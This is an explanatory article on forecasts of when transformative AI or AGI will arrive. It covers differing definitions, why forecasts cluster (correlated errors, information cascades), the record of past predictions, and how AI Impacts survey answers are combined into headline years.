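# Timelines for transformative AI: why forecasts cluster, why catastrophe persuades, and how forecasts affect what they predict

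## What AI timeline forecasts measure and why agreement can mislead

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. AI researchers, company executives, economists and hobby forecasters all publish them, and governments, investors and charities use them to judge how soon to prepare. Most of the forecasts concern either transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Today's forecasters have almost no track record on this question, so readers tend to treat forecasts as reliable when many informed people name similar years. How reliable those forecasts are depends first on whether they predict the same thing, and then on why they agree.

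### An event, a definition and a spread of probabilities

A full timeline names an event, defines it tightly enough that two people could agree on whether it has happened, and spreads probability over the years in which it might. Much of what reaches the public is a single year. Suppose an imaginary forecaster gives these chances that some milestone will have arrived:

| By the end of | Chance that it has arrived |
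|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2032 | 30% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2065 | 70% |
| 2100 | 80% |

Her median forecast, the year by which she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, is 2040, and a newspaper would probably report only that year. Yet she thinks each year from 2029 to 2032 is about twice as likely as 2040. She gives each of those four years about a 5% chance, each year from 2033 to 2040 half that, and each year after 2040 less than 1%. She also leaves a 20% chance that the event happens after 2100 or never.

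The median is also a poor measure of how much she changes her mind. If a disappointing test result leads her to move five points from the years before 2032 to the years after 2065, her median jumps to about 2046, but if good news leads her to move five points the other way, it comes forward only to 2038. A group's median is the middle value of its members' answers, and it can hide even more. Five people who answer 2029, 2030, 2045, 2080 and 2100 have a median of 2045, which only one of them gave. An earlier point on the curve is more useful to someone who wants to prepare for an early arrival. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a comparison of five groups of forecasters by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, therefore lists the year by which each group saw a 25% chance.

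### Transformative AI, AGI, HLMI and FAOL

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions in current use. Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and the researchers checked it. Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 purely by its consequences. Forecasters who need something measurable often substitute a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or the automation of a large share of cognitive labour. Definitions of AGI mostly concern ability. OpenAI's founding charter defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, while other researchers compare AI with a well-educated adult on tests of reasoning and memory.

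The research group AI Impacts uses two further milestones in its surveys of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much harder test than the usual ones for AGI because it covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, so a forecast of HLMI could refer to either definition. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as also requiring economic deployment, but the survey's definition requires only that the machines could be built.

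High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) have similar definitions, since, as 80,000 Hours points out, an occupation is made up of tasks. Yet the median forecasts for the two in the 2023 survey were 69 years apart. This gap looks at least partly like a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of a question.

The other gaps reflect real differences between the definitions. A system that did two-thirds of all paid work, by value, as well as an ordinary employee but at twice the wage would be AGI on the economic definition. It would be neither HLMI nor FAOL, because it would leave a third of the work undone and cost too much, and at that price it would not transform much either. A system that could only invent materials and industrial processes, but made the world economy grow ten times faster, would be transformative AI and meet none of the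 other three definitions.

Forecasters also differ over which moment they mean. A capability may exist inside one company well before firms routinely use it, and its effects on productivity or employment may take longer still. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a firm around one. Sarma and colleagues conclude that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Two people who name the same year may also disagree. If one expects AGI in 2035 and the other expects an economic transformation in 2035, the second probably expects either earlier AGI or very quick adoption.

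### Where agreement comes from

Forecasts cluster when they are closer together than the evidence alone would explain. This is hard to tell from the dates, because people who look at the same good evidence should also reach similar conclusions. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and people who extend the trend to month-long projects will arrive at much the same year. But their agreement cannot reveal a flaw in the evidence. If METR's tasks are a poor guide to ordinary work, everyone who extended the trend will be wrong in the same direction.

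Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal. The methods do differ, but the people who answer the surveys, trade in the markets and choose the models' inputs all saw ChatGPT arrive in late 2022, and that one surprise could have moved all of them. The common shift is therefore better evidence that the surprise was large than that separate lines of inquiry led to the same answer.

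The form of the question can also pull answers together. According to Sarma and colleagues, rewording a question about the same milestone can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, and everyone who fills in the same questionnaire is influenced by the same wording. Forecasting websites also influence answers because they need checkable criteria, which tend to be narrower, and so easier to meet, than what most people mean by AGI.

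A shared method has much the same effect. Some models date AGI by estimating when computers will match the brain's computing power, and estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude. A modest change in such an input can move the result by decades, so ten people who keep the default inputs will agree on a date that mostly reflects the defaults. Forecasters who consult AI models may be acquiring another common method. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different models, so people who consult several of them could pick up the same mistakes from each. This danger seems to lie mostly in the future, because the human forecasters in the comparison still had about half the squared error of the best model.

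Forecasts can also agree because forecasters copy other people. Some herd, moving their stated forecast towards other people's whatever their own evidence suggests, while others defer to a person whose judgement they trust. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites work by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in which people's predictions became more alike once they could see one another's, and the crowd could become less accurate.

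People can agree about AI timelines without any contact with each other, because those who think AGI is near are more likely to start an AI company or answer a question about AGI on a forecasting site. 80,000 Hours suspects this kind of selection among company leaders, who also need to raise money, and among Metaculus users, who seem unusually keen on AI. Forecasts cluster by community rather than around a single date. Political forecasters with less interest in AI, for example, gave much later dates, though they did so before ChatGPT was released.

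### How many independent forecasters a group is worth

The loss from shared errors has a simple formula. Let each of n forecasters miss the true date by an error with the same variance, σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors: 0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical. Adding up the variances and the covariances of all the pairs gives the variance of the group's average:

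σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent forecasters would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation for yes-or-no votes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the general point that a set of estimates with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent estimates, often a remarkably small number.

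With 100 forecasters and ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3 independent forecasters. Ten forecasters would give 2.7, and a thousand would still give 3.3, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows this limit in real data. Nine AI models judged the same material with an average correlation of 0.391 and were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges; the last four added only 0.22 to that total. For three AI forecasters with the correlation of 0.77 reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the formula gives about 1.2, while the paper gives approximately 1.3.

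If 100 forecasters each have a typical error of ten years and their errors are independent, the group's average will typically miss by one year. The average will typically miss by about five and a half years at ρ = 0.3 and about nine and a half at ρ = 0.9, which is hardly better than one forecaster alone. Yet the forecasts agree much more closely at ρ = 0.9, where they typically fall about three years from their own average, compared with more than eight at ρ = 0.3. Someone who sees only the forecasts would therefore trust the group most when its average is least accurate.

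That comparison keeps each person's typical error at ten years. If better evidence had instead cut everyone's error to three years, with no correlation between errors, the answers would cluster just as tightly, but around an excellent average. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell the two groups apart. This may be why *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), which compared expert panels' judgements with what later happened, found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel did. Estimating ρ requires outcomes to compare with the forecasts, and there are none yet for AGI. The 0.3 above is an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure.

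### How sensible people can settle on the wrong answer

The formula takes the correlation as given, but a model from economics shows how copying can produce it even when everybody reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who choose one after another, a situation Abhijit Banerjee studied independently in a paper published the same year. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. In an information cascade, each person rationally follows the earlier choices and so adds no new information.

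Suppose people take turns predicting whether a milestone will come early or late. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each person's private evidence, or signal, points to the right one 70% of the time. Anyone who is undecided follows their own signal.

The first person has only their own signal, so they announce it. Suppose it is "early". The second person can infer that signal from the announcement. If the second person's signal is also "early", they say "early". If it is "late", the two signals cancel and the odds return to even, so the second person goes with their own signal and says "late". In both cases, later people can infer the second person's signal from their answer.

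Suppose the first two people both say "early" but the third person's signal is "late". The third person then knows of two signals for "early" and one for "late". The "late" signal cancels one of the "early" signals, and the remaining one gives a 70% chance that "early" is right, so the third person should say "early" despite their own signal. They would also have said "early" if their signal had agreed, so nobody can learn anything from their answer. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third and says "early" whatever their own signal is, as does everyone after them.

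If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel and the third person starts over, and this repeats with each new pair until one agrees. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and they disagree with probability 0.42. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%, however many people follow. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about 1%.

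An error rate of 15.5% is better than one person's 30% but very poor for a large group. A hundred people who pooled their signals and followed the majority would be wrong far less than once in a thousand, while a cascade of any length does about as well as a majority of five. The exact figure depends on what undecided people do. In the original paper they toss a coin, which raises the error to about 24.7%, since the second person's agreement may then come from the coin. The group does even worse if the first person is slightly better informed and the others know it, because the second person defers at once and the whole group relies on one person's evidence.

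A cascade is also easy to break, because people who join it later add no information to the few private signals that started it. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that, under the coin-toss rule, public news can be enough to break a cascade even when it is weaker than one person's private signal.

AI forecasters are in a somewhat different position because they can name any year. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that cascades normally require people to choose among only a few options. If someone who would have said 2040 hears 2030 twice and settles on 2033, others can still see that this person's own evidence pointed later. Banerjee's model produces cascades over a continuous range of options, but it gives no reward for a near miss. Extra options also help less when evidence is weak. In the 2021 paper's calculations, going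 from three options to 49 brought no improvement when signals were right only 51% of the time. And many decisions that rest on timelines offer only a few options anyway, such as whether to change career or fund a laboratory.

Publishing the reasoning behind forecasts is a better protection. If people can see the evidence behind earlier answers as well as the answers themselves, each person's evidence adds to what the group knows, even when that person goes along with the crowd, and enough contrary evidence will eventually change the group's view. For the same reason, it helps if forecasters publish their independent impression, which is what they would believe without taking other people's conclusions into account, alongside their final date.

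## Published predictions since 1950 and the claim that AI is always twenty years away

Nobody can yet check today's forecasts of AGI, but the dates given in some older ones have passed. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by 2000 computers would pass his conversation test, by convincing a judge that they were human, about 30% of the time. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of such forecasts, includes a 1965 claim by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Failures like Simon's helped to create the joke that AI is always twenty years away. If the joke is accurate, forecasters tend to predict AI the same number of years ahead whatever year they are writing in, and their agreement is poor evidence about when it will arrive.

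### Ninety-five predictions with dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compared the claim that AI is always twenty years away with published predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

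The dates came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer where a source reported several experts. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, Armstrong used it uncorrected, since the two kinds of prediction were about equally common. Some phrases needed a judgement call, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range with a midpoint of fifteen years or a date thirty years away.

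The predicted years were so scattered that gaps of half a century between predictions were common. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 others. That is 36% of the total, so nearly two-thirds of the predictions did not fit the claim that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala described the expert figure as weak evidence that experts prefer this range.

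They also looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed, found a similar pattern of distances, and concluded that newer predictions probably contained the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and that it had not arrived by the end of 2010. The failures would include all three groups from 1980, two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of the failures would be ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions, even though the mix was the same each year. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter distances on average than the full set. If the distances are similar, later forecasters were probably choosing from a different mix.

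### Experts, non-experts and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging result was that experts and non-experts predicted almost the same pattern of dates, which suggested that expertise added nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed with her. The column they had used to identify experts apparently recorded how each prediction was justified. The label "expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts, while experts who offered a model or an argument counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups.

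Armstrong then counted the predictions again by profession for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, using the edited data described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. AI Impacts had removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and had added some missing predictions, leaving 65. It also replaced Armstrong's single year with the first year in which a person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median dates below cover only predictions made since 2000, but the shares include earlier ones.

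| Group | Median date | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share 75 or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The groups are tiny, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He still saw a clear preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the "others". Among AI researchers outside AGI the preference looks slight, since almost as many of them put AI at least 75 years away. The preference is strongest among people who work on AGI or write about the future for a living, whereas a habit common to all forecasters should have produced similar distances in every group.

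AGI researchers may predict earlier dates because they know more, or because their field attracts optimists. 80,000 Hours suspects the same kind of selection among company leaders. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gaps between groups' predictions as a rough upper limit on this selection effect. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. The dates alone don't show how much of each gap comes from selection and how much from knowledge.

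### The Maes-Garreau law

The Maes-Garreau law is the claim that people predict a breakthrough will come just before the end of their own lives. Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the years by which people expected to be able to copy their minds into computers with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched in every case. The suspected motive is a wish to escape death, since anyone who lived to see the technology might never have to die.

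Maes did not keep her data, so Kelly collected predictions of the "singularity", the moment when superhuman AI makes the future unimaginable. He found that about half of the forecasters would live to see their predicted date if they reached 100. That is much weaker support than Maes had reported. Kelly's test is also lenient, since a thirty-year-old can name any year in the next seventy and still pass.

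In a stricter test, Armstrong and Sotala took the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's year of death and compared that year with the predicted arrival of AI. Only 12 of the predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts used the edited data to measure the correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they placed AI. If everyone expected AI at about the age of eighty, thirty-year-olds would put it fifty years away and seventy-year-olds ten, so the correlation would be strongly negative. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

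The law therefore seems to fail for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* leaves open the possibility that it holds for mind copying, which would save the forecaster's life much more directly. Maes's talk was about mind copying, so her result and the later ones may both be right.

### People with early dates are more likely to publish

Datasets of public statements leave out people who never published their views. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates are more likely to be published. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to be worried or excited than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher will probably find the first person's book more interesting. Compilers can also overlook denials. When Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, the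 original dataset included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

A similar loss can happen even when compilers are careful. AI Impacts gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because the others have no reason to. The median of all ten expected dates is 2050, but the median of the published dates is about 2025.

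The real effect appears smaller. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people, assuming that people need less reason to answer a questionnaire than to make a public statement. The dates in some surveys were up to 23 years later than those in the statements, and the rest roughly matched. AI Impacts estimated the overall bias at less than a decade.

Publication bias could also make published forecasts keep placing AI about the same number of years away. If people tend to publish only when they expect AI within about 25 years, those who expected it in 2010 would have published around 1990, and those who expect it in 2035 would have published around 2012. The predicted date would appear to slip by 25 years even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

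### When a constant distance is reasonable

Convenience is an obvious explanation for why predictions stay about twenty years away. Twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the researcher wrong before retirement. But an honest forecaster can also keep predicting twenty years, depending on what she thinks remains to be done.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress by "insight", meaning new ideas that nobody can foresee. If AI needs only a known amount of grind, a forecaster should keep naming the same year, and the predicted wait should shrink by one year every year.

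If AI needs a new insight, its predicted arrival can stay the same number of years away as time passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks the missing idea has a 3.4% chance of turning up in any given year. The chance that it has not turned up after t years is 0.966^t, which falls to one half after about twenty years, so her median forecast is twenty years away. If ten years pass without the idea and she learns nothing else, her median is still twenty years away. A radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years also has an even chance of lasting another twenty years, however long it has already lasted.

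She probably doesn't know the yearly chance, though, and in that case each failure should lower her estimate of it. Suppose she starts out treating every yearly chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of n years without success, averaged over all those chances, is 1/(n + 1). After n failed years, the probability that the next m years will fail too is therefore

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

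This equals one half when m = n + 1. After 20 years of failure her median is 21 years away, and after 60 years it is 61. Her median would stay at twenty years only if she kept getting encouraging news.

AI Impacts notes that some reasonable forecasts stay the same number of years away as time passes, so a constant distance is only modest evidence of bias. It is also unclear how constant the distance has been. In the edited dataset, the correlation between a prediction's year and its distance was just 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, which is too short a period to test a claim about seven decades. The six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance one time in 64. Yet when Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers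 in the 1970s, their median answer was fifty years, although his questionnaire had no option between twenty and fifty.

AI Impacts therefore rates the evidence for a fixed period of 20 to 30 years as weak. Sarma and colleagues, who call the pattern "moving horizon" bias, also caution that it comes from a limited dataset. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2018 AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions, from individual statements to large surveys. The 95 that Armstrong and Sotala analysed are a small part of that record.

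### Brain comparisons and the thirty-year version

A constant distance to AI is much harder to excuse in forecasts based on computing power. They assume that steady progress in computing will produce AI, so the wait should shorten as computers improve. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked a family of these forecasts that estimate how much computing AI needs by comparing it with brains or evolution. He began with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010. His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that used similar biological comparisons. According to the summary in Alexander (2022), *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052.

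Yudkowsky invoked "Platt's law", the claim that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date it is made. Cotra's median was close to that, at 32 years away. The builder of a model with many uncertain inputs can adjust them, perhaps without noticing, until the answer feels sensible, and thirty years may be what feels sensible.

Alexander called this argument "kind of a low blow" and pointed out that the law is not exact, since Moravec's date was 22 years away and Cotra's was 32. Others in the debate thought the law hardly mattered, because Yudkowsky's main objection was to the method and did not depend on past predictions. He argued that a brain and a computer program may use computation so differently that how much one needs is no guide to how much the other needs.

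Two forecasts by different people, 32 years apart, are weak evidence for a law. But Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, so he was not accusing her of optimism. Anyone who always predicts that an event is thirty years away will eventually give too late a date, and Cotra's forecast may have done so. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, though he thinks most of the report's disputed assumptions have held up well.

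### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

For a while after 2016, forecast dates seemed to move later. Zhang and colleagues found that most earlier surveys had produced dates between 2035 and 2050, while most later ones produced dates between 2040 and 2070. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus then moved earlier, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the distance fell from fifty years to seven. If it had stayed at fifty years, the 2026 forecast would have been about 2076.

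AI researchers' forecasts moved less. Their median for high-level machine intelligence fell from 38 years away in the 2022 survey to 24 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 figure is within Armstrong and Sotala's popular range, but the 14-year drop in a single year shows that the distance was not constant. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review by the research group Convergence Analysis, found that most of the recent medians it collected were 10 to 40 years ahead. By 2026, Alexander was describing a discussion in which forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and some leaders of AI companies put AGI one to four years away.

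Forecasters cannot have chosen dates this close for fear of being proved wrong, because they will still be working when the dates arrive. But they can also keep repeating the same short timeline as years pass. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and was still saying so twenty months later. The reader compared this with Elon Musk, who promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025.

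The comparison with Musk may be unfair to Amodei. His first statement was about an AI that could converse like a well-educated person, while the later one seems to have been about an AI that could do original research. If so, he gave dates for two different milestones rather than pushing one date back. In any case, two statements are too few to show a habit. Predictions from early 2026 that AGI was one to four years away will be easier to judge by early 2030, provided the forecasters keep to the same definition.

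## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of how the question is put

Surveys can reach researchers who would never predict a date publicly, so they avoid much of the bias in collections of published predictions. Respondents also answer the same set of questions, which should make their answers comparable. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, which has questioned researchers who publish AI papers four times since 2016. Most readers know each survey only for the year by which the researchers as a group see a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That year depends heavily on how AI Impacts asks the question and combines the answers.

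### Four surveys since 2016

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts invited people who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. For the October 2023 survey, it added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people replied. The questions stayed almost identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) gives a 2023 response rate of 15% and describes the 2016 rate as somewhat higher.

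The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed the answers of 1,580.

| Survey | Publication venues | Year of a 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
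|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 6 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey and changed it to 2060 after small corrections to its code and data.

The year that researchers forecast stayed almost the same between 2016 and 2022, so their answers don't fit the joke that AI is always twenty years away. The forecast in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues was also 2060, for a slightly different milestone.

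The date for HLMI then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, which included the release of GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that adding the new venues had no notable effect on opinion, so researchers' expectations do seem to have changed. Their views about particular abilities changed less. AI Impacts also asked about 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, which respondents put 27 years away. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, the contrast suggests that respondents based their HLMI dates more on a general impression of AI's progress than on a fresh count of what machines still couldn't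 do.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts puts every question about dates in two formats and assigns them at random. Half the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give the number of years until the milestone is that likely. The other half receive three periods and give the probability that the milestone will arrive within each. Nobody sees both formats. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a re-analysis of the 2023 survey, lists the raw answers. These are the medians for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL):

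| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing said in 20 years. Those asked how likely it was within 20 years said 30%, and their median estimate reached 50% only at 40 years. Respondents were randomly assigned to a question format, so differences in knowledge are very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

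The same pattern holds for single occupations. People asked for the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among people asked instead for the year by which that probability would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each question format and found a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years in one format and within 34 years in the other. They don't know which format gives more accurate answers, so they weight both equally. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

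The choice of format distorts comparisons over time less, because AI Impacts uses both formats in every survey. Even the 34-year figure from 2023 implied an earlier date than the combined figure from 2022. The surveys are much better evidence of a shift toward earlier dates than of the year researchers actually expect.

### Every task or every occupation

The choice of milestone made an even larger difference. The published years were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, although by the survey's definitions FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Adamczewski treats the two as the same question worded differently. Grace and colleagues are a little more cautious about equating them, because people can disagree about how tasks relate to occupations.

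The researchers who ran the survey don't know what causes the gap, but they list several differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about FAOL, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last that machines can take over. Thinking about difficult cases could easily push the date back. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations. Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although they were told to ignore adoption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that people may expect society to reserve at least one job for humans. One such job would postpone FAOL indefinitely for anyone who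 took the question to be about adoption.

AI Impacts could test part of this by leaving out the list of occupations for some respondents. The gap has narrowed but not closed. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey the 50% year was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, a gap of 56 years.

Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap from the 2023 survey but give HLMI an easier definition, which covers only most professions. An earlier date for HLMI would be unsurprising under that definition, so using it can make the gap look easier to explain than it is. The definition comes from a different survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which first appeared in short form in 2014. Its respondents gave HLMI in this sense a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

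That range includes both of AI Impacts' latest headline years, 2047 and 2042. But AI Impacts' respondents gave those dates for a much harder milestone, so they were in effect much more optimistic about progress than Müller and Bostrom's. The three results therefore don't show a decade of steady expert agreement on the 2040s.

### From three answers to one year

Each respondent gives three points on a curve that shows how likely the milestone is to have arrived by each year. AI Impacts fills in the rest of the curve with a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start at zero and have two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. For each respondent it picks the two numbers that minimise

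Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability in the respondent's i-th answer and p̂ᵢ is the curve's probability for the same year.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points, but usually not through three. Some fits miss badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Under the formula, this error is no worse than turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined result hardly changed because most of the original fits were acceptable.

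The method of combining the curves matters more. For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of all respondents' probabilities, and its headline forecast is the year in which that mean reaches 50%. Taking the mean of the respondents' years instead would be useless, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 1,310 years for HLMI and about 784,000 years for FAOL.

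Adamczewski uses the median probability for each year instead. Three imaginary respondents show what difference this makes:

| | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2040 | 90% | 20% | 5% | 38% | 20% |
| Chance by 2080 | 100% | 95% | 10% | 68% | 95% |

The optimist raises the mean in 2040, and the sceptic lowers it in 2080. The median is not affected by how extreme they are, so it starts lower and then climbs faster. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted.

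Neither the mean nor the geometric mean of the odds is clearly the right way to combine the answers. The mean barely changes if a sceptic answers 0.1% instead of 1%. Averaged with an answer of 10%, the first gives 5.05% and the second 5.5%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 1.0% for the first pair and 3.2% for the second. But with that method a single answer of 0% can reduce the whole group's result to zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

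### How the 2023 headline moves to 2073

Adamczewski also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving each milestone equal weight. His table shows the years by which the group as a whole reaches each probability:

| Milestone and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts FAOL slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

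The headline forecast moves by 26 years even though the survey answers are the same. Most of that shift probably comes from including FAOL, since a rough interpolation between the table's first two rows suggests that the mean of both milestones would also reach 50% around the 2070s. Using the median instead of the mean mainly affects the ends of the range, bringing the 80% year for the merged milestones forward to 2103.

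Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging the milestones is an improvement, and very low confidence that using the median is. Both 2047 and 2073 are therefore defensible summaries of the same answers. He would prefer people to quote two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, rather than a single year.

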